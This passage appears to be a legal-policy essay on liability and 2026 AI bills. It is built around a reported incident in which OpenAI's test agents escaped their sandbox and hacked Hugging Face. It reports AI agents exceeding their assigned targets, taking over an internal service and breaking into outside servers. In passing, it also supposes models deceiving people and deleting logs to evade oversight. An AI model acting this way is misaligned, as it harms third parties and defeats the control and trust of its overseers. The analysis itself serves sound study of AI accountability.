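Prosecutors lack a defendant who intended the access, because OpenAI's engineers neither chose Hugging Face as a target nor knew that the agents were attacking it. Justice Department rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such hacks under the current statute.

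Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, objects to the argument that the agents themselves chose Hugging Face on purpose, because it would treat a model as a legal person. Voss is a software developer, not a lawyer, but the objection seems sound, since a court cannot usefully fine or imprison a model. If a man orders his dog to attack someone, the law holds him responsible because he wanted the attack, but OpenAI did not want the attack on Hugging Face.

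The intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is hard to meet when nobody intended the harm, but it is easily met in cases of misuse, because a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network intends the break-in. The agent's developer normally commits no crime unless it knowingly helped the criminal.

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could bring a case even when nobody intended the harm. One offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers damage that a person causes recklessly, by consciously ignoring a known risk. A prosecutor could argue that running a hacking test with the safeguards off and a connection to outside systems was reckless.

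But the recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. It fits a hacker who breaks into a server to look around and carelessly wipes a disk. OpenAI may have been careless about whether its agents would get into other companies' servers at all, and this offence does not cover that.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite are limited because both defendants intended the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating worm had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The case shows that a hacker can be guilty without picking each target himself, so it would be a good precedent against a developer that told its agents to break into whatever they could find. But Morris wrote his worm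 to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built its sandbox to keep the agents in. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent vehicles a software update, so it intended the access even though it didn't intend the damage the update caused.

A better argument for prosecution relies on repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly plead ignorance. After several such incidents, a developer knows what its models may do. That helps prosecutors, but knowing something may happen is different from intending it. Criminal law often treats a result as intended, or as equivalent to intended, if the person was practically certain it would happen. A developer that expected nearly every test run to end with its model inside a stranger's server would be in serious legal trouble,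 but one that expected this in one run in a thousand would have been reckless at most.

British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, one offence can be committed recklessly, but the law firm HSF Kramer reads it as covering someone who intentionally acts against a computer and is reckless about the resulting harm. The firm doubts that the offence applies to someone who didn't know the act would take place. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm. A legislature would have to define "release" to include a model that escapes from a test.

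US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose to amend the CFAA. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). OpenAI plainly knew this, because it was measuring hacking ability, so a trial would probably focus on its safeguards. The bill would also cover misuse, since liability wouldn't depend on who wanted the hack. Its penalties, which Murphy said could include prison for executives, are severe for what may be ordinary carelessness.

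Without such a law, prosecutors tend to charge whoever was closest to the harm. After one of Uber's driverless test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. They declined to charge Uber, although investigators had found that the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The breach of Hugging Face had no equivalent of the safety driver to charge.

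### Employers, carelessness and defective products

A victim can also sue for compensation. The CFAA allows lawsuits only over violations of the act, so the problem of intent comes up again. Most claims would instead rely on tort law, the general law on compensating people for wrongful injury.

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful and knew nothing about them. If this rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that nobody there had known about the attack. But the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* suggests giving agents legal duties partly because an agent must have a duty to breach before it can commit a tort.

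Even with that change, an employer's liability might not cover the most serious cases of misalignment. Voss quotes a comparison by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles guests too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The agents at Hugging Face resembled the rough bouncer, because they were still working on OpenAI's task, though by forbidden means. A model that had abandoned its task for some goal of its own would be more like the bouncer who left his post. In cases of misuse, the criminal who hired the agent and gave it orders looks more like its employer than the developer does.

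Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had earlier proposed with Dean Ball to regulate AI companies rather than their models, also defends negligence as the best foundation for this area of law. It does not require that anyone intended the harm or that the developer sold or released anything, so it can cover a break-in during testing, the theft of a poorly guarded model, or the careless publication of a dangerous one.

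Hugging Face would have had good evidence for such a claim. In May 2026, two months before the breach, OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was later running. In the paper, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. When the researchers switched on OpenAI's ordinary safety filters, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs and stopped every attempt to exploit a flaw. So OpenAI already had published evidence that agents look beyond their assigned target and that its filters stop them.

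OpenAI could answer that engineers who remove a car's brakes for a crash test do nothing wrong, because the test requires it. This is a fair defence of switching off the filters, but a weaker defence of leaving the agents a way out, since testers who remove a car's brakes should be especially careful about where it can roll.

Negligence law is less effective against a developer that did everything its competitors do. Weil (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts ask fairly narrow questions about care. If a man in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety methods, not whether they should have built that kind of model. But established methods don't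 reliably prevent misalignment, so a company could follow all of them and still build a dangerous model.

Weil expects the same limit to apply to misuse. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, published while SB 1047 was before the California Legislature, he wrote that a developer that did the standard testing would probably not have to pay if someone later defeated the safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

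Ramakrishnan identifies another gap, which he calls the remedial black hole. Suppose a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the developer did not intend to deceive anyone, and negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. The customer may get nothing. Hugging Face might have faced the same problem, because much of its loss was the cost of replacing credentials and hiring investigators. A court would have to decide how much of that counted as property damage.

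To close the gap, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. SB 1047's autonomous-conduct clause made much the same comparison. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so that a victim with no access to the developer's records could still get a trial. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a driverless car running a red light, from which a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

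Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It may suit chatbots that companies sell to the public. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out, when it opposed SB 1047, that this kind of liability depends on sale or distribution. Hugging Face therefore could not have relied on it for the harm that OpenAI's research model did.

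The law can shift responsibility towards a customer who misuses a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill based on product liability, would make a deployer liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*.

### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

Some activities remain dangerous however carefully people do them. If a company blasts rock with dynamite and a stone hits a passer-by, it must pay even if it took every sensible precaution. The same goes for someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbour. Lawyers call this strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil thinks courts should apply it to the development of frontier AI.

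His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. A rule based on reasonable care rewards a company for following current methods, while strict liability gives it a reason to look for better ones or to hold back a model until they exist. Under strict liability, officials don't have to decide which precautions work. Legislators don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is either, because a company whose systems cause no accidents would owe nothing.

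Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance as soon as they begin using a model internally, even before releasing it. An insurer would have to estimate the model's danger before covering it, and could refuse or charge more if the developer tested its models carelessly.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability counts the harms of a model but not all its benefits. A model that finds security flaws can help hospitals repair their software and help criminals attack it. Much of the benefit goes to patients and others who pay the developer nothing. If the developer must pay for every attack but earns only part of what the repairs are worth, it may keep a useful model off the market. Negligence avoids this because a court can consider the benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

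Weil answers that developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm if the benefits exceed it. That works where the customers receive most of the benefit, but not in cases like Ramakrishnan's. The objection is strongest for misuse, since the ability that helps the criminal is often the one that helps everybody else. It is weaker for harm without a bad actor, because hospitals gain nothing from a model's tendency to break into servers that nobody mentioned, although the persistence that makes an agent useful may contribute to that tendency.

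Courts may not agree with Weil. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Suppose a project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company running the project is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, however much a court orders it to pay. Its own expected cost is therefore $100 million, only a tenth of the expected loss, even under strict liability.

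Now suppose that $500 million of extra safety work would remove the danger completely. The work is worthwhile for society because it prevents $1 billion of expected loss. But it would save the company only $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

Insurance reduces the gap. If the company had to buy cover for another $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million, raising its total expected cost to $200 million, still well short of $500 million. Weil accepts that some catastrophes would exceed any plausible insurance policy, and that the worst might leave no working courts to sue in.

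A law that required the safety work in advance wouldn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards. This is the best reason to doubt that lawsuits can replace duties that apply before harm occurs. But the example assumes that everyone knows the odds and which work would help, and regulators know neither with any confidence. Weil even argues that they could not write rules that ensure safety, short of banning models above some level of capability.

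Weil proposes *punitive damages*, or payments beyond what is needed to compensate the victim, for near misses. In his example, an AI system fails to recruit enough people honestly for a risky drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining. The drug company didn't want this, and the injuries are small enough for it to compensate. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have done far more damage. Weil would make the responsible company pay for that larger risk as well.

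In the example with the $1 trillion catastrophe, liability for near misses would have to add $900 million to the company's expected cost. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the project would produce one near miss on average, and a court could charge $900 million for it. If there were only ten, the chance of a near miss would be 1 in 100, and the court would have to charge $90 billion, nearly everything the company has.

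Weil concedes that his method fails if warnings are rare. They might be, because a misaligned model that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse. In that case he would consider requiring developers to get official approval, as drug companies do.

The breach of Hugging Face is the sort of near miss that Weil had in mind, but it also exposes a practical weakness. To set the damages, a court would have had to estimate how likely such agents were to cause a catastrophe, and somebody would have had to sue. OpenAI had admitted what happened and could easily afford to pay, yet Hugging Face had not sued when Voss wrote. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

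Liability may also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are, because a company that investigates a risk creates documents that a victim can later use in court. This especially worries Ramakrishnan because society depends on developers to discover and explain the risks. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, since a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. Both effects seem real, as a record helps a company that acted sensibly on what it found but hurts one that found a problem and carried on. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that liability is not enough and that government or neutral experts must be able to check developers' work before harm occurs.

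### New liability laws

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, Axios reported. The loss was trivial, but the case is useful for comparing laws because the user apparently only wanted a place in the class.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. If the fitness class had been in California, neither the user nor the developer could have avoided liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. But the law doesn't create a new duty, so the customer who lost her place would still have to show that the user or the developer had been careless, or find another basis for a claim.

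Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would go further. A victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Because some torts depend on a state of mind, courts would presume that the agent had whatever state of mind they would infer from similar conduct by a human, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

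Of all these proposals, SB 358 follows the argument from harm without a bad actor most closely, because its strict liability provision excludes misuse. If the fitness fan had told his agent to hack the system, the developer would not be strictly liable under the bill. The bill also sets no minimum amount of harm, so it could apply to a break-in at a single company.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft federal CLAIM Act of October 2026 would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) wrote in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties have an especially good claim to this help, because an unhappy customer can switch to another company's model, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself that way.

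The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adopt, would impose strict liability only for disasters. These include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months, as well as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempt deployers and users from this liability. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly or on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

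The model bill also covers misuse, and the institute gives the example of helping somebody develop a bioweapon. The bill's high threshold protects small developers and ordinary software companies, but it means strict liability applies in the cases where the company is least likely to be able to pay. The breach of Hugging Face would not have come close to the threshold. SB 358 has the opposite weakness, since it covers small harms but has no special provision for catastrophes.

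The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set separate liability rules for AI. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios. An unreleased research model is not commercial software, so the revised directive probably won't help the victim of a break-in during testing.

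Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, have therefore again called for liability rules. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said these members worry that the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has insisted that the AI Act is enough, but a fine under the Act doesn't compensate the victim.

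### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Most tort cases begin after an injury, but this suit seeks to prevent one. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They do not ask for compensation.

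The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices. They include building AI systems that improve themselves, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. A company can do both without releasing a model, so an order against these practices would cover unreleased models. No court has ruled on the claims.

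Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks, which are mostly dangers of misuse. But according to Swenson, the central allegation is that the companies cannot stop "their own creations" from causing catastrophic harm, and the complaint cites harmful actions by AI systems as well as attacks. A court could accept that allegation without identifying anyone who intended harm.

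The groups will have to persuade a judge that developing such models is already unlawful, which is difficult when no statute forbids it. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to halt a whole industry's research. To do so, the judge would have to decide which models count as new, what safety work may continue, and when the companies may start again. A legislature or specialised agency is better equipped to make those decisions.

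The complaint also uses the companies' own warnings against them, including statements that AI could one day destroy humanity. This is reasonable evidence that they knew about the danger. But if such statements help win the case, executives at other companies will have a good reason to stop making them.

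## The federal bills of 2026

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Eleven months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a narrower form of *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them keep their rules on how people deploy and use AI.

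Andrew Ng and the governments of France, Germany and Italy had drawn a similar line between the technology and its uses to argue that lawmakers should not regulate the technology itself. Obernolte and Trahan used the line to divide authority between the federal government and the states. That division matters for harm without a bad actor because rules on deployers and users do little about a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment. If states may regulate only use, protection against such harm depends mostly on what Congress enacts and on general law such as negligence.

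### The Great American AI Act

Most of the draft's duties came from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework covering both the internal use and the release of their models. Smaller developers with revenue above $50 million would have had to publish a report with each new frontier model. Both groups would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day.

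The draft went further than SB 53 on audits. Every six months, a large developer would have had to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a private auditor, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. SB 53 requires only that a company follow its own plan. But Bullock (2026) pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something* that it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the precautions inadequate. CAISI could have fined a company for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

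The draft also defined a critical safety incident differently from SB 53, which covers loss of control only if someone is hurt but can cover deception of the developer even when nobody is. The draft did not require actual harm, and it left out deception. OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing under the draft that the breach of Hugging Face was not reportable, because the lack of injuries would not have mattered. But a model that deleted log entries to hide its conduct from engineers might not have counted unless they had also lost control of it.

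State laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause the deaths or damage. The draft left out that condition, so it could also have covered harm that builds up gradually. If AI agents defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, the $1.5 billion total could pass the draft's damage threshold even if no single fraud came close.

The sponsors acted before the July breach. Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill. Those abilities are alarming mainly because criminals and hostile states could use them. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for its focus on loss of control, according to a Roll Call article reposted by ArcaMax.

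### Where development ends and use begins

The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft would probably have overridden SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. General laws would have stayed in force, so California could still have sued OpenAI for breaking the state's consumer protection rules.

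Bullock, who works at LawAI, thinks courts would have read the clause more broadly than its drafters may have intended. He compares it with a case in which federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated the slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by banning the use of a model whose developer had not trained it in a particular way.

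State laws on children's chatbots are hard to classify as rules on use or rules on development. Suppose a state forbids companies from offering a chatbot that encourages teenagers to starve themselves. This looks like a rule on use, but it is also a rule on development if only retraining would make the chatbot stop. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that chatbot laws would be unaffected, whereas Bullock thought some might not survive. Classification is hardest when nobody intends the harm, because the behaviour appears in use but its cause may lie in training.

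Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Their argument is stronger for rules on development than for rules on use. A hospital in Ohio can follow Ohio's rules while one in Texas follows Texas's, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the industry was still campaigning for a single set of rules in late November. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are largely the same, so they add little to the patchwork. But other state measures also regulate development, and Bullock expects that the draft would have overridden several of them, including a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce illegal deepfakes.

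Bullock adds that states lack the staff and expertise to run a serious auditing scheme. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, so auditors may compete to give developers the least trouble. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules and withdraw bad auditors' licences. That is a good reason for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without overriding state laws.

Steinhauser objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock also worried about future state laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, and a three-year ban would have blocked any laws they might have adopted from 2027 through 2029 as the dangers became clearer. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

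### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had breached Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) kept the earlier draft's rules on frontier models and left out its sections on schools, jobs and other subjects. Its bill number is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

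The bill has three tiers, all for developers:

- *Frontier developers* have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report incidents and publish a report with each release.
- *Large frontier developers* have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must have a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
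- *Very large frontier developers* have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verification organisation must continually assess whether their precautions are adequate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested covering companies based on their spending, and the bill partly does so. But it also sets a minimum revenue, so a company that raised $5 billion from investors and had no customers would still avoid the two upper tiers. The company would at least face fines for failing to report an incident, while it is unclear whether it would under SB 53.

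The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than both the June draft and California's law. The definition again includes deception of the developer, and it covers loss of control even if no injury results. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred.

Under this rule, OpenAI might have reported to the Commerce Department before the attack on Hugging Face began. By July 7, OpenAI's staff had discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. If that counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 10, the day before the break-in began. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control," so OpenAI could have argued that no report was due because staff had repaired the service and regained control. Even with a report, officials might not have acted within a day. SB 53 did not require OpenAI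 to report even after the attack.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53's, including the clause about a model that evades its developer's or user's control, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the weapons clause. This may close the gap in SB 53 for cases where a gang uses a model to help build a tool for attacking a power grid, then carries out the attack itself. So the bill improves on California's law for misuse as well as misalignment.

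Much of the bill applies before release. Large developers must regularly send the government an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the verification organisations must examine internal use too. The bill also includes clauses on deception and loss of control, which a legislator worried only about criminals would have little reason to include.

Some sponsors linked the bill to the breach. Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had just broken "out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such incidents should not be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The published text is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI's announcement, so the breach probably influenced the sponsors' speeches more than the bill's wording. In August, another sponsor,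 Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were due to introduce an AI Kill Switch Act on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and require the companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This resembles the termination obligation Stuart Russell proposed in 2023.

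The July version of the FRONTIER Act still preempted state law, but on fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state law on who pays for damage, such as Rhode Island's proposed strict liability for AI agents, would probably have survived because it concerns none of the three subjects.

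### Approval before release, or evaluators inside the company

Federal preemption of state AI laws lost support in the autumn. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override those laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go further. They also asked for binding government standards and for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The groups cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes.

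According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three main proposals by early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

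Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues note that requiring approval before release would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Events in July show the limits of that practice. At the government's request, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. That same day, agents in OpenAI's hacking test set up a new message board and reached the internet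 again. The test used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, and a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to the research model.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of its AI research.

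Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She used the argument that AI can cause harm without a bad actor more directly than Senator Wiener ever did in defence of SB 1047.

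A test before internal use might not have stopped the July breach either, because agents first got out during training. But evaluators working inside OpenAI might have heard about the warnings in May or the alert in June, and they would have had less reason than OpenAI's staff to keep the test running.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the breach. Concern about misuse would not have justified this rule, because a criminal who orders an attack intends it. The rule would still need to deal with careless deployers. If the wholesaler's invoice agent enters a supplier's network with a password it should not have had, the developer may have to pay for a mistake that the wholesaler could have avoided more easily. Congress could let the developer recover some of the money from the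 wholesaler.

| Proposal | Who bears the duty | When it applies | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developers with revenue above $50 million | Internal use, release and after incidents | Reportable without injury |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Any frontier developer, with more duties for big spenders | Development, internal use, release and after incidents | Reportable without injury, as is deception of the developer |
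| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release | One of Schiff's stated reasons for acting |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Before internal use and before release | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

### Anthropic's draft and the test of imminence

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or "the model evading its developer's controls". The last of these could cause harm without a bad actor.

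The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

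Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop foreigners from using the company's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock considered the lack of due process a serious problem, whether or not the decision was justified. The July FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry differently. It lets the Commerce Secretary act first, but a provisional order lasts only 45 days and a final one 90 unless renewed. The developer can also demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

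Both proposals use the word "imminent", which suits a planned attack fairly well. Attackers buy materials, choose a target and set a date, so investigators can find signs that an attack is near. A misaligned model may have no plan until it meets an obstacle. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face's credentials on July 10 and began breaking in the next day. A week earlier, nobody could have shown that an attack on Hugging Face was imminent, although the agents' tendency to break into systems was already visible.

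Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but in any given year the damage will probably not occur. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean that the harm is about to occur would have to let the model run. The evidence would be another obstacle, because it would come largely from tests, and Uuk and colleagues doubted that such tests predict behaviour in real use.

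The FRONTIER Act softens the test by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away, like the risk of fire in a house with faulty wiring. If courts read the definition this way, the Secretary could stop a model because of a dangerous tendency. Courts may reject this reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost meaningless.

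A strict test is reasonable for an emergency power, since officials who could halt any model on a vague suspicion might abuse that power. Other rules must then deal with dangers that are serious but not yet urgent. The SAFE AI draft does this with binding standards. The FRONTIER Act has outside assessments but no binding standards, and Anthropic's draft let outside evaluators certify themselves. Hashim credited Anthropic's draft with good provisions on security and for handling containment failures, which the FRONTIER Act lacked.

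### Open weights, company influence and frozen rules

Developers of open-weight models have reason to worry about all of these proposals, but the burden varies. The July FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment and report, which these developers can produce. An emergency order would be less useful once the weights were public, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger independently running a downloaded copy.

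For an open-weight model, approval before release is the heaviest burden and also the last good opportunity to stop a dangerous one. Liability is a problem, as it was in SB 1047, when a customer's further training accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could limit its liability to behaviour that was already present in the original model or that cheap, ordinary changes predictably cause.

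Some critics expect the regulated companies to influence the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers choose and pay the organisations that examine them. Bullock wrote that under Anthropic's proposal, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The July FRONTIER Act addresses this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules, and the threat that an organisation will lose its licence if it approves inadequate precautions. But it also protects licensed organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason for them to be strict.

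The SAFE AI draft would use government evaluators, who would not depend on developers for fees. They would need enough expertise to challenge the engineers they work beside, and the government would need enough money to hire them. The office that would run the FRONTIER Act faces a similar problem. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the office's tasks, which include licensing auditors, reviewing every developer's incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

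Large companies might also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied that it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not start-ups. The spending tiers largely support his claim.

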